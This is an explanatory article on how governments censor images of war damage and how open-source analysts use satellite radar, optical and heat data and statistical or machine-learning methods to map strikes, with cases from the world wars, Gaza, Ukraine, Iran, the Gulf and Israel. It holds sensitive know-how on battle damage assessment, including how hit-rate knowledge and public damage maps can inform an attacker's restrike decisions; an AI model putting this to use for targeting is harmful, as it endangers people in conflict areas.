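# Automated open-source intelligence and the censorship of war damage

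## Damage assessment, censorship and open sources in wartime

Damage censorship is any legal, commercial or informal limit on showing where weapons landed in a war and what they destroyed. Governments have practised it since at least the First World War, when it mostly meant controlling newspapers and the post. Open-source intelligence, meaning findings drawn from material that anyone can obtain or buy, now undermines it. People with no security clearance compare satellite images from before and after a strike, match phone videos to particular streets, and track aircraft by the radio signals they broadcast. Part of this work is automated, meaning that a program flags damage, objects or places without a person inspecting each image. Some of these programs are models trained on examples, and others apply a fixed statistical test.

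Censors and outside analysts have repeatedly worked against each other in Russia's war against Ukraine, in the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, during which Iran also struck the Gulf states. The information censors had to hide varied considerably between these cases, but it always included at least some of what an attacker wants to know after a strike.

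### What counts as damage

Battle damage assessment is the military term for judging what an attack hit, how badly, and whether the target still works. The US Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) sets out three levels. Physical damage assessment estimates how much of the target the weapons broke. Functional damage assessment estimates what the target can still do and how long the enemy will need to repair or replace it. Target system assessment covers the larger network the target belongs to, such as an air defence system or a chain of command.

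The guide follows one strike on a headquarters through all three levels. Analysts first find structural damage to 40 percent of the building's west wing. They then learn that the wing held sensitive communications equipment and that the headquarters has stopped directing its forces. At the system level, subordinate commanders near the front have to switch to slower, more vulnerable communications, and their coordination suffers badly.

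An overhead image can show physical damage such as a broken wing, but not whether the radios have gone silent. A small hole in a roof looks much the same whether the room below contains wrecked machinery or nothing. Analysts infer loss of function from the physical damage, and militaries add intercepted signals and human informants, which outsiders mostly lack. Sometimes there are visible signs of function or its loss, as when aircraft return to a patched runway or a power station's chimney stops smoking. But when an outside analyst writes that a strike "destroyed" a base, the image has usually established only the physical damage.

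In 1998 the US Air Force already listed open sources among the materials for judging physical damage, along with weapon video and reports from ground spotters. Officers still train in damage assessment, for example in the Joint Targeting School's five-day *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026).

### Why an attacker wants the result

The immediate use of a damage assessment is to decide whether to strike again. A battery that fires a missile over a thousand kilometres does not see the impact, so it needs other sources to learn even whether the missile hit the intended point and exploded properly.

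Suppose an attacker needs six hits on an airbase and believes that 5% of its missiles get through the defences. It must fire 120 missiles to average six hits. If it learns that the rate is really 15%, it needs only 40 and has 80 left for other targets. In either case, the chance of getting at least six hits is only a little better than even. For a 90% chance, it must fire 184 missiles at the lower rate or 60 at the higher one, which is still a saving of about two-thirds. This assumes that each missile's fate is independent of the others', which is doubtful when a large salvo can exhaust the defenders' interceptors.

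Historical hit rates have been higher than either figure. According to Delaney of the University of Waterloo, Germany launched 10,386 V-1 flying bombs, an early type of cruise missile, against Britain in 1944–45, and 2,420 of them (23%) exploded in the London target area. At that rate, six hits would take about 26 launches.

An attacker's ignorance can also hurt the defender. If the true hit rate is 15% but the attacker still believes it is 5% and fires all 120 missiles, 18 hit instead of the six it expects. Hiding successful hits may lead the enemy to waste missiles or give up, but it may also lead to more hits on the target. The case for secrecy is stronger when the enemy has trouble aiming, because an attacker that doesn't know where its weapons land cannot correct its aim.

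British intelligence used true but selective reports to mislead the Germans in 1944. According to telescoper.blog's *Doodlebug Summer* (2014), the Germans had little idea whether their V-1s were overshooting London or falling short. They relied in part on Garbo, a spy who was working for the British. Garbo could not simply lie, because some bombs hit well-known places and some carried radio transmitters that revealed where they landed. So he would report accurately, but only on impacts to the north-west of the city. The British hoped the Germans would conclude that they were firing too far and shorten the range. Any modern collection of strike videos can mislead in the same way if a censor has helped choose which ones get out.

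### Other reasons for secrecy

Governments have rarely censored war damage only to keep the enemy from correcting its aim. In September 1944 Germany began firing the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile used in war, and the British government said nothing about it in public for two months. Hall (2021), in *‘Flying Gas Mains’*, attributes the silence to fears that publicity would cause panic at home, give the Nazis free propaganda, and help the launching units. He argues that the danger of mass panic or defeatism had all but gone by 1944, but that ministers went on citing it.

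Allies are also an audience for images and reports of war damage. During the German bombing of 1940–41, Britain wanted its people to appear both steadfast and wronged, partly to win support in the United States. A state that hosts foreign bases has a different problem, because pictures of a burning base remind its own citizens of the harm the alliance may bring them.

Economic motives for censorship are stronger in the Gulf than they were in wartime London. In Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026), Jim Krane, an energy specialist at Rice University, said that censorship in the Gulf was as much about economics as security. Dubai in particular markets itself as a safe place to live and invest.

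Another motive for censorship is to avoid embarrassment. *Censorship*, a local history of south London by Friends of Burgess Park, notes that Britain's wartime press notices and mail censorship hid military blunders as well as other information. Outsiders can rarely distinguish this motive from the respectable ones, because the same order serves them all.

### From the First World War to embedded reporters

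The British battleship *Audacious* struck a mine off the Irish coast on 27 October 1914 and sank that evening. Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the fleet, asked the government to keep the loss secret. He worried more about prestige and morale than about the lost fighting strength, according to Scientific American's *Battleship Disaster Coverup, 1914* (2014), though the Admiralty also had good reason to keep the Germans from exploiting a weakened fleet. But passengers on the liner *Olympic*, many of them American, had watched and photographed the sinking ship, and American readers saw a picture in November. Germany had accepted the loss by 19 November. The British government did not admit it until 14 November 1918, three days after the war ended.

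Censors could not hide air raids completely, because thousands of people could see and hear them. Under the Defence of the Realm Act of 1914, the government could send newspapers a "D notice" restricting what they printed. When a Zeppelin, a German airship, bombed Camberwell in south London, the press reported the raid but left out exactly where the bombs fell. One Bedfordshire newspaper published a full account of the raids, with addresses and names of the dead, in December 1918, according to World War 1 Luton's *Stories of airship raids finally revealed*.

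In the Second World War, censors again stopped the British press from naming particular bombed towns or giving casualty figures. According to Hall, this caused bitterness in the worst-hit places and rumours with grossly inflated death tolls. In the Pacific, Japanese kamikaze pilots crashed their aircraft into ships, and by an American estimate about 27% of their attacks in the Philippines hit. Admiral Nimitz banned all news of them until 12 April 1945, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. President Roosevelt died that day, and the kamikazes got little coverage even after the ban ended.

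By the Vietnam War, most American homes had a television, and the Pentagon's concern had shifted to what the American public saw of a distant battlefield. General Westmoreland, who had commanded the US forces, said afterwards that television "can paralyze this country". Susan Carruthers, a historian at the University of Warwick, told Michigan Public that such views led to greater efforts to restrict visual media. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the military embedded reporters, letting them live and travel with its units. Formal censorship was fairly light, and closeness to the troops encouraged a sympathetic view.

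None of these methods reaches a camera in orbit or a witness with a telephone.

### The data

Optical satellites photograph the ground in daylight and through clear skies. Sentinel-2, part of the European Union's free Copernicus programme, has pixels 10 metres across and can provide a usable image of the same place about every five days, or less often under cloud. The American company Planet photographs most of the world's land every day at roughly 3 metres. Vantor, also American, has ten satellites that can resolve objects about 30 centimetres across. They can return to a priority site 15 times a day and deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. A hangar 50 metres square fills 25 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image and nearly 28,000 in one of Vantor's.

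Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from microwave echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The European Union's Sentinel-1 provides free data with a resolution of roughly 5 by 20 metres, and repeats the same track every 12 days with one satellite or every six days with two. Companies such as ICEYE in Finland and Umbra in the United States sell radar images with a resolution of 25 centimetres or better, and can return to a chosen place within a day. Damage appears as a change between passes, either in the strength of the echo or in how closely the two passes match.

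Heat sensors are far coarser. The VIIRS instrument, carried on weather satellites run by the US agencies NASA and NOAA, has pixels 375 metres across, and each satellite passes over a given place about twice a day. NASA posts the hot spots online for free within about three hours. VIIRS can detect a fire much smaller than a pixel, which makes the data useful for finding a burning fuel depot. But it also detects gas flares and grass fires, and it may miss a missile strike that starts no lasting fire.

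Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and height about twice a second by a radio signal called ADS-B. The position is usually accurate to within tens of metres. Volunteers own most of the receivers, which are cheap, and websites such as ADS-B Exchange pool the data. The signals can show airliners turning away from a closed airport or tanker aircraft gathering before a raid, as long as the crews leave the transmitter on, but they contain no images of damage. Radio emissions that the sender does not mean to make public are harder to suppress. For example, HawkEye 360, an American company, locates ships by their radar, using 30 satellites that revisit most places about every hour.

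Phone video shows the finest detail of any source, but it arrives on no schedule. It belongs to whoever filmed it and then, in practice, to the platform that hosts it. Jake Godin, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, recalled that in the Syrian civil war, footage of a bombing could be on YouTube about an hour later. Someone still has to work out where the camera stood, a task called geolocation, and often needs a recent satellite image to settle the location. Phone video is also the source that police can most easily target. Michigan Public counted more than 300 arrests in Qatar and 375 in Abu Dhabi during the 2026 war, for filming and for spreading information that the authorities called false or misleading.

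### What software adds

A square of land 250 kilometres on a side, the width of a standard Sentinel-1 image, contains 625 million pixels of 10 metres, too many for a person to search for one damaged warehouse. A program can compare every pixel with earlier passes, rank the places that changed most, and repeat the process after the next pass at almost no cost. This helps most in places that reporters have not drawn attention to. According to News.at's *Forscher wollen Konflikte mit Satellitendaten analysieren* (2026), conflict records based on news reports have systematic gaps, and researchers in Zurich have combined such reports with satellite data to find non-lethal violence that the text alone misses.

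The output is a list of places to check, and it may be long. A method that wrongly marks one in a hundred undamaged buildings as damaged will make about a thousand such errors in a city of 100,000 buildings, perhaps many times the number that missiles hit.

Programs can analyse only the images that satellite owners release. Privacy International's *The new space race is already a war race* describes a market in which companies increasingly control Earth-observation data and keep the most advanced capabilities from public use. Governments can press those companies informally to withhold images, or use shutter control, the legal power to order a licensed satellite operator to do so. During the 2026 war Planet first delayed its Middle East images and then withheld new ones indefinitely, at the US government's request. It restored the supply in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence*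 (2026). In November, however, Ballinger and Toombs's *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (2026) still described a blackout lasting much of the year, and two weeks later Columbro's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reported that newsrooms were getting fewer and poorer images. Better software would have helped newsrooms only with the images still available, which came mainly from lower-resolution public satellites and, in small numbers, from other sellers.

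### When censorship counts as ineffective

During the V-2 attacks, the British public knew about the weapon but knew much less about where the rockets fell and the scale of the damage. Hall calls the secrecy ineffective, and his evidence supports this for the weapon itself. Londoners knew that rockets were hitting them, and were already using the name V-2, well before Churchill told Parliament. Meanwhile they joked about "flying gas mains", after an early guess at the cause of the explosions. But Hall also quotes Norman Longmate, an army officer in London at the time and later a historian of the attacks, who had no idea how badly other parts of the city were suffering and attributed this to successful censorship.

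Censorship of a strike is ineffective against a given audience if that audience can establish the hidden fact, in the detail it needs, while the knowledge is still useful to it. For an enemy command planning its next salvo, that may be a matter of hours or days. A home public deciding whether to support a war or leave a city has longer, as do foreign publics, including investors and the voters of allied countries. By this test, censorship hid the loss of the *Audacious* from the German navy for about three weeks, a delay that may have been worthwhile. It hid the loss from American newspaper readers for nearly as long, until the middle of November, and in Britain the secret officially lasted four years.

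The enemy command may have its own satellites and agents, so a further check is needed on whether it already knew about the damage. If it did, neither publication nor censorship affected what it knew, whatever their effect on everyone else.

Censorship can partly succeed. It may only delay a fact, as with the addresses in the Zeppelin raids, or blur it, so that people know of a strike but not where it hit or how bad it was. It may also leave a fact discoverable, but only with more money, more hours of work or a greater risk of arrest. The experts whom Michigan Public interviewed in April 2026 described something like this, saying that censorship had worked to some degree and had made their jobs harder. Censorship may also hide a fact for good. Nobody can list examples of that, so any set of known cases will make censorship look weaker than it is.

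## Damage maps made from free radar images

When American companies stopped releasing pictures of the Middle East in 2026, outsiders could still use Sentinel-1's radar images, although these sometimes arrived late. Researchers use several methods to find damaged buildings in such images. Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer at University College London, tests whether the strength of the radar echo has changed. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, of the Conflict Ecology lab at Oregon State University, measure how closely one radar pass matches another. A group based mostly in Zurich trained a program on examples of damage from Ukraine.

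Only the Zurich program uses machine learning. The other two methods are statistical procedures that a student could carry out by hand for a single pixel. News reports often miss this difference. The Debrief, for example, used the headline *New AI Tool Uses Free Satellite Data to Reveal Warzone Destruction* for a statistical method that compares each place with its own past and calculates how unlikely the change is.

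### The strength of the echo

An intact building has flat walls and right-angled corners that can send a radar pulse straight back to the satellite, so a collapse can weaken the echo. *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) also shows places where the echo grew stronger after the destruction and others where it hardly changed. Ballinger's test therefore looks for a change in either direction.

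The method in Ballinger (2024), in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, uses about 30 images from the year before the war and about five from the two months after the date of interest. For each pixel, the program works out the mean echo in both periods and divides the difference by a measure of the pixel's ordinary fluctuation:

t = |m₂ − m₁| / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

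Here m₁ and m₂ are the mean echoes before and after, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. The pooled standard deviation, s, measures how much a single reading typically differs from the mean of its own period.

In an invented example, a warehouse returns an average of −8 decibels over 30 passes before the war and −10 decibels over four passes afterwards, so the echo has lost about 37% of its power. If the pooled standard deviation is 0.8, the standard error is 0.8 × √(1/30 + 1/4), or about 0.426, and t is 2 divided by 0.426, or about 4.7. If the echoes from an unchanged pixel fluctuated independently and followed a bell curve, a value that high would turn up about once in 20,000 tests. But a standard Sentinel-1 image has about 425 million pixels, so chance alone would produce more than 20,000 such values in it.

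The score depends heavily on the number of later passes. After a single pass at −10 decibels, the same warehouse would score 2.5, and after two passes 3.4. A free plug-in for mapping software, which egyptintel explains in *تتبّع ما لا يُرى*, has a default cut-off of 3.3, so it would first flag the warehouse after the second pass. A strike in the middle of the window also lowers the score. If two of the four passes came before the missile, the mean would fall by only one decibel and the score would be 2.3 at best.

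Sentinel-1 passes over a place on both northbound and southbound tracks, and it records two polarisations, or orientations of the returning wave. Ballinger's program calculates t for each of the four combinations and keeps the largest. This helps when the damage is visible from only one side, but it also makes false alarms by chance more common.

### What an AUC of 0.87 means

Ballinger compared the scores with labels from UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre, whose analysts mark damaged buildings by eye in much sharper optical images. Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* reports that the full evaluation covers more than two million building outlines in 30 cities in Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan, Syria and Iraq, and that the method has an AUC of 0.87.

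AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of damaged buildings that the method detects against the share of undamaged ones that it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off score. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen damaged building has a higher score than a randomly chosen undamaged one, so a method with an AUC of 0.87 ranks about 87 of every 100 such pairs correctly. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

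The AUC does not reveal what share of the flagged buildings are really damaged, which statisticians call precision. Nor does it give the recall, the share of damaged buildings that the method flags at the cut-off in use. Both depend on the cut-off, and precision also depends on how common damage is. The software's own page, *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, lists results for an earlier set of 873,072 buildings, of which these are a selection:

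| City | Share of buildings damaged | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 57% | 0.83 | 70% | 88% |
| Mariupol | 31% | 0.74 | 61% | 86% |
| Chernihiv | 3.3% | 0.87 | 53% | 44% |
| Kharkiv | 0.85% | 0.84 | 30% | 28% |
| Kramatorsk | 0.22% | 0.88 | 12% | 6% |
| Kremenchuk | 0.11% | 0.93 | 2.7% | 2.8% |

Kremenchuk has the highest AUC of any city on the page and one of the lowest precisions. The method's overall accuracy there was 98.8%, which is lower than a program that flagged nothing would have scored. The rarity of damage does not fully explain the low precision, since precision reached 98% in Bucha, where 1.6% of buildings were damaged. An analyst at the start of a war does not know whether the method's precision in the next city will be closer to Bucha's or Kremenchuk's.

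In the 2024 paper, Ballinger used the UN labels to choose a separate cut-off for each city, but nobody has such labels in the first weeks of a war. With a single cut-off for all 12 cities, precision was 40% and recall was 73%.

Most of the errors lie close to real damage. The median distance to a damaged building was 31 metres for wrongly flagged buildings and 175 metres for those correctly classed as undamaged. Rubble may have spread into the pixel covering a neighbouring building, or that building may have had damage to its walls that UN analysts could not see from above. Such errors matter little when working out which districts were bombed, but more when establishing which of two adjacent hangars a missile hit.

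### A classifier trained on Ukrainian damage

Dietrich and colleagues in Zurich objected to Ballinger's evaluation of the t-test. He had counted every building without a UN label as intact, although the UN analysts could have missed some damage, and shells could have landed after the date of their image. Dietrich's group instead took its undamaged examples from the same places in 2021, the year before Russia's full-scale invasion.

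Their own program started from 10,934 places in 18 areas of Ukraine that UNOSAT had marked as destroyed or severely damaged. For each place, they took the radar echoes from a reference year and a later three-month period. They reduced each series to seven numbers, such as the minimum, the median and the standard deviation. Two periods and two polarisations gave 28 numbers for each place and satellite track.

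These numbers go into a random forest, a standard machine-learning model, with 50 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mean echo in the later period is below some value. The training algorithm picks questions that separate the damaged examples from the undamaged ones, and the forest combines the trees' outputs into a score between 0 and 1. The group trained the model on four areas, including Mariupol, and tested it on the other 14.

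With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier had a recall of 85%, a precision of 67% and an AUC of 0.81. The group also ran Ballinger's t-test on the same examples, and it had a recall of 76%, a precision of 62% and an AUC of 0.76. The comparison favoured the t-test in one respect, because Ballinger had set his cut-off using Chernihiv and Kharkiv, which supplied 61% of the test examples. But the classifier had learned from Ukrainian cities and from the same definition of damage that the group used in the test. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifier is better in Ukraine, but only weak evidence about how the two compare elsewhere.

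About a third of the test examples were damaged, a far higher share than in most cities at war. The group also reported results for a stricter cut-off of 0.655, chosen to bring precision to 90%. But if the true-positive and false-positive rates at that cut-off held in a city where 1% of buildings were damaged, precision would be only about 15%.

The national total could also contain many false alarms. The group estimated that the first two years of war had damaged more than 400,000 Ukrainian buildings, or 2.7% of those larger than 50 square metres. At the strict cut-off, the model also wrongly flagged 2.7% of the undamaged test examples. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the national map averages the scores over each building and discards any building that the model had already flagged before the invasion. But the group found much more damage far from the front than would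 be expected from the World Bank's figures, and thought that most of what the model flagged there was construction and other ordinary changes.

### How closely two passes match

Radar also records the phase of each echo, meaning its position in the cycle of the wave. Sentinel-1's waves are about 5.5 centimetres long, so the phase can reveal shifts far smaller than a pixel. Coherence measures whether the phases in a small block of pixels still fit together from one pass to the next:

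γ = |Σ a b*| / √(Σ|a|² × Σ|b|²)

In this formula, a and b are complex numbers that give the strength and phase of the same pixel on two passes, b* is b with the sign of its phase reversed, and the sums run over the block. For four neighbouring pixels with equally strong echoes, coherence is 1 if all four phases change by the same amount between passes. It is 0.5 if three change by the same amount and the fourth change differs from theirs by half a cycle, and 0 if the four changes are spread evenly around the cycle.

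A collapsed building lowers the coherence between radar images, but so do growing crops and new construction. To account for these other changes, Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025), in *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*, compared two sets of coherence values. For the first, they paired each wartime pass with a series of pre-war passes. For the second, they paired a pre-war pass from a similar time of year with other pre-war passes, keeping the intervals the same. They counted a place as damaged if the first set of values was much lower than the second. They made more than 3,200 coherence images from 321 radar images.

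They checked the results against UNOSAT's labels from 12 dates in the first year of the war. In areas suited to the method, it detected 86.2% of the labelled damage and correctly identified 98.8% of the undamaged examples. The paper's summary says the method detected 92.5% of the damage labels, but that figure is the overall agreement, the average of these two rates. Across all of Gaza, the method detected 74.8% of the labelled damage. About 14% of Gaza's buildings stood in unsuitable areas, mostly sparsely built places where coherence had been low even in peacetime.

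The false alarm rate of 1.2% comes from running the method on images from two years before the war. This is a good check on whether seasons and ordinary construction cause false alarms, but it doesn't measure how often the method flags an intact house beside a bombed one, which was Ballinger's most common error. The UN labels are also imperfect. Scher and Van Den Hoek cite a check after one earthquake in which this kind of labelling missed 27% of the damage.

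The timing of the detected damage is stronger evidence that the method works. Scher and Van Den Hoek found an average of 2,300 newly damaged buildings a day in the first six weeks of the war. The rate fell by 78% during the ceasefire of late November 2023. It didn't reach zero partly because the radar passes missed the exact start of the truce. By the end of the war's first year, the total had reached 191,263 buildings, or 58% of those in the territory. Long before then, more than 120 news articles had cited the lab's early estimate for northern Gaza, according to Scientific American, at a time when satellite companies were limiting their optical images.

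The pair had previously mapped damage across all of Ukraine, in a study that *Science of Remote Sensing* published in 2025. Those results took three months to arrive. In Gaza, they had results within hours of a satellite pass, compared with weeks for a UN assessment.

A related method needs only one radar image from after the attack. According to *Using public satellite imagery*, from LMU Munich, Daniel Racek and colleagues at the university established each pixel's normal pattern of coherence, then calculated how likely a new drop in coherence would be if nothing had happened. The Debrief presented this method as AI. The researchers tested it in Beirut, Mariupol and Gaza, and it can produce a new estimate every 12 days.

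### Lebanon and the problem of rare damage

Conflict Ecology monitored 2,489,231 buildings in Lebanon between 28 February and 4 April 2026 and flagged 2,154 of them, or fewer than one in a thousand. A false alarm rate of 1%, slightly lower than the one in Gaza, would alone have produced about 24,900 flags.

If 2,000 of the buildings were damaged and the method caught 86% of them, 1,720 of its roughly 26,600 flags would be correct, or about 6.5%. For 90% of flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 13,000.

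The lab must therefore have had a much lower false alarm rate in Lebanon than in Gaza. Even if all 2,154 of its flags were wrong, the rate would be below 0.09%, about a fourteenth of the Gaza figure. That does not show that the flags are right or how many damaged buildings the lab missed.

The simplest way to get fewer false alarms is to raise the cut-off, but this can mean missing much more of the real damage. When Dietrich and colleagues moved theirs from 0.5 to 0.655, precision rose from 67% to 90%, but recall fell from 85% to 47%. That trade-off suits a newspaper that wants ten certain examples, but probably not someone looking for the one base that a government has kept quiet about.

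Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second pass. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate on each pass would become 0.01% for the two together, or about 250 buildings in Lebanon. Some false alarms are independent, such as those caused by wet ground or parked lorries. But a house that its owner has knocked down will look different from the pre-war image on every later pass. Waiting also delays the results. In Gaza, a second pass confirmed 64% of first detections within 12 days and 80% within a month, but a few took about six months to confirm.

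Analysts can also check the flags against other sources. They can discard flags where maps show no building, which removes most of the farmland, look for burn marks in Sentinel-2's optical images, or search for videos that someone has already matched to the location. These checks work best where other people have noticed the strike. At a closed military base in a country that arrests people for filming, the only available check may be an optical image with 10-metre resolution. Analysts who discard every unconfirmed flag will therefore tend to miss the damage that censors have hidden most effectively.

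Random errors are scattered, while bombing often damages several neighbouring buildings, so dropping isolated flags as well would remove some errors. It could also remove real damage, such as a hangar hit by a single missile through the roof. In Gaza, Ballinger found that the t-test slightly underestimated damage where it was sparse.

Other evidence from Lebanon suggests that the count of 2,154 may be too low for some purposes. According to Dezeen, Bellingcat found that at least 46 of 54 towns and villages in the area of southern Lebanon under Israeli occupation since the April ceasefire were heavily damaged or flattened. Both findings could be accurate, since much of the destruction may have come after 4 April, and buildings already in ruins before 28 February would not show up as new changes. But a strict filter that missed many damaged buildings could also explain the gap.

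### What radar maps leave out

Bellingcat updates its t-test map once or twice a week, as new Sentinel-1 data arrive. That is too slow for an enemy deciding whether to fire again the same night, but the enemy might still use the map to decide whether to attack a factory or a bridge again the next week.

Small damage often doesn't show up on these maps. A crater a few metres wide fills only part of a 10-metre pixel, and 26% of the buildings in Ballinger's 2024 sample were smaller than one pixel. Coherence is sensitive to smaller movements, but Scher and Van Den Hoek worked with pixels 40 metres apart, so they could not always distinguish neighbouring buildings. Because radar images are taken at an angle, they can sometimes show a broken wall that an overhead camera would miss, but Bellingcat warns that a drone strike on the side of a high-rise does not readily appear in its tool. This is a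 large gap in the Gulf cities, where such a strike can frighten tenants and investors without bringing down the tower.

Steep ground causes other errors. Dietrich and colleagues note that the version of the Sentinel-1 data they used is not fully corrected for slopes, and that their method may be less reliable in mountain towns. This is a small problem in Ukraine but could be a bigger one in Iran.

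A flag also doesn't show what caused the change. The radar signal changes in much the same way after an airstrike, an accidental explosion or a demolition, and it also changes when someone builds something. With the plug-in, egyptintel found clusters of change beside a rural runway, and commercial optical images showed that the cause was new construction. Where two armies are firing into the same town, an investigator can't tell from the radar signal whose shell caused the damage. The date of the change narrows the possibilities, but it is known only to within the interval between satellite passes.

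### Why sharper images have not solved the problem

Images with pixels half a metre across show collapsed roofs and scattered rubble that Sentinel-1 cannot resolve. Researchers have for years trained neural networks on such images of floods, storms and earthquakes. Training them to detect war damage has been harder, partly because there are few labelled examples.

*Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi and colleagues, 2024) used the networks that had won an international contest on natural disasters to assess damage in Mariupol. It compared one image from July 2021 with one from August 2022, using labels for 6,310 buildings in the worst-hit 16 square kilometres. In the training runs, the networks learned from three quarters of the area, and the researchers tested them on the remaining quarter, repeating this for each quarter. The best network reached an F1 score of 69%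 with two classes of damage and 59% with three. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

According to its page, the t-test achieved an F1 of 71% for Mariupol using free images with far larger pixels. Half-metre pixels therefore gave no obvious advantage, even to networks trained on other parts of the same city. The two studies used different sets of buildings and counting rules, so the comparison does not show that the t-test is better.

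Detecting damage in a city that the network wasn't trained on is harder still. Ballinger cites a 2021 study of Syria by Hannes Mueller and colleagues, who trained a network on pictures with half-metre pixels. Its AUC for Raqqa was 0.87 when the training data included that city, but only 0.58, not much better than chance, when they trained it on Aleppo alone. A network learns to recognise damage among the roofs, sun angles and camera characteristics in its training pictures. If these change, it may mistake an ordinary shadow for rubble.

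Researchers call this domain shift, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model on some labelled pictures from the new place. *Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation* (2026) adapted the winning entry from the same contest to pictures taken after Hurricane Ida. Damage detection failed entirely without the retraining, while the best retrained version averaged an F1 of about 56% over four grades of damage. Retraining would be harder in a war, because someone has to label damaged buildings in the new place before the model is of any use there.

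Bellingcat argues that the t-test avoids the problem because it compares each pixel only with its own history. That is mostly right, and it is probably the best argument for using simple statistics in a new war. But the user still has to choose a cut-off, and the best one for Ukraine may not be the best for Iran. The t-test's AUC also ranges from 0.67 in Avdiivka to 0.93 in Kremenchuk. Ballinger suggests that the results were worse in Syria and Iraq because the reference images already showed destruction from earlier fighting.

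Cost also favours radar. By Ballinger's estimate, a single set of high-resolution pictures of Ukraine would cost more than $13 million.

### Maps of Iran and the Gulf

Conflict Ecology published its first results for Iran within two weeks of the war's start. According to The Jerusalem Post, Scher and Van Den Hoek compared a Sentinel-1 pass from 28 February, before the attacks began, with passes on 2 and 10 March. The Washington Post reported widespread damage in Tehran and the southern city of Shiraz, and more than 40 damaged structures in Bandar Abbas, which has a major naval base. Similar radar data had already revealed hits on Israeli military bases in the war of June 2025.

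By 17 April the lab had finished a nationwide assessment of Iran and Lebanon, covering 28 February to each country's ceasefire. Conflict Ecology's *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026) lets users look up counts by district, compare the flags with optical images and download the data. A program produces the flags automatically, and the lab describes them as preliminary.

The same month, Bellingcat released the Iran Conflict Damage Proxy Map, which applies Ballinger's t-test to Iran and the Gulf states. Clicking on a pixel shows a chart of its past echoes, with lines marking the range that contained 99% of the pre-war values. The echoes from one group of warehouses in south-west Tehran were consistently outside this range from 14 March.

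People do most of the work after the program's first search. Bellingcat describes starting with a zoomed-out view of Tehran, looking for large clusters of probable damage, and comparing them with public maps that name military sites. The researchers then checked each place in Sentinel-2 images, which were still available at the time. They found damage at the Valiasr Barracks in central Tehran, a Revolutionary Guard compound near Isfahan, and the Fath air base near Karaj. The map also showed large clusters on both sides of the Khojir missile complex, near buildings where Iran reportedly makes solid fuel.

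This procedure favours places that an analyst already considers likely targets. A workshop that no public map labels as military could score just as high but get less attention. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, tried the t-test on Iran and raised a similar point. Its commentary values the method for getting around government control of commercial images, but argues that deciding where to look takes regional knowledge that the program does not supply.

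In the Gulf, the map flagged a damaged fuel tank at the port of Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates and a building that looks like a warehouse at Al Udeid, the air base in Qatar that houses a major American command centre. A Sentinel-2 image showed a large black patch on the building's white roof. Qatar's defence ministry had said that at least one Iranian ballistic missile struck the base in early March. The two images are consistent with that account and suggest which building was hit, but neither shows what was inside.

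## Israeli censorship and the Iranian missile hits of 2025 and 2026

On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, soon said the attack appeared "defeated and ineffective", and an Israeli military spokesman said the country's air bases were still operational. On 2 October Planet photographed Nevatim, an air base in the southern desert. Researchers led by Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies counted about 32 impact points in the picture, with damaged hangars and a crater on a runway. *Satellite images show dozens of Iranian missiles struck near Israeli air base* (Brumfiel, 2024) reported the count on 4 October.

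The officials had some grounds for calling the attack "ineffective", since Lewis himself thought the damage was fairly limited and Israel said it had lost no aircraft. But few people who heard that word would have guessed that 30 missiles had landed on one base. Lewis said that if Nevatim was typical, more than half of Iran's missiles had got through. He guessed that Israel had left the base undefended to save interceptors for its cities, which would also have been useful for Iran to know.

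The army discloses some damage. After Iran's attack of April 2024, it released its own footage of construction equipment repairing a taxiway at Nevatim, and AP published a Planet satellite image that matched the footage.

### How the censor works

Israel's military censor is a unit of the army's intelligence branch. Its powers come from emergency regulations that Britain issued in Palestine in 1945 and that Israel kept after independence. In *Shnitzer v. Chief Military Censor* (1989), the High Court of Justice overturned a ban on an article criticising the head of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. The court ruled that the censor may stop a publication only if it is nearly certain to cause serious harm to state security.

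A 1988 general order requires anyone publishing material "concerning state security" to submit it to the censor first. Editors decide which stories fall under the order, according to +972 Magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship*. They can reach the censor over WhatsApp, and the censor may clear a story, cut parts of it or ban it. Outlets that disobey risk fines, closure or prosecution. No outlet may tell its audience that the censor has changed a story. The censor can also act after publication, and in 2025 it ordered the newspaper Haaretz to delete a column that gave the locations of missile strikes in Tel Aviv.

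Editors submitted 17,176 items to the censor in 2025. It ordered cuts in 4,974 of them and banned 753, about a third of the total, according to News Times' *Israel’s censor silenced 5,700 reports in 2025* (2026). From 2011 to 2023, it averaged about 2,300 cuts and 320 bans a year. These figures do not show how many of the items concerned missile damage, or how many stories editors dropped without submitting them.

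During the war of June 2025, the censor issued rules on impact sites. An order of 16 June, which France 24 (2025) published, banned filming damage at or near military sites. It banned broadcasting the exact address of an impact in civilian areas near security facilities. It also banned wide shots of any impact site from drones or fixed cameras, presumably because nearby landmarks would reveal the location.

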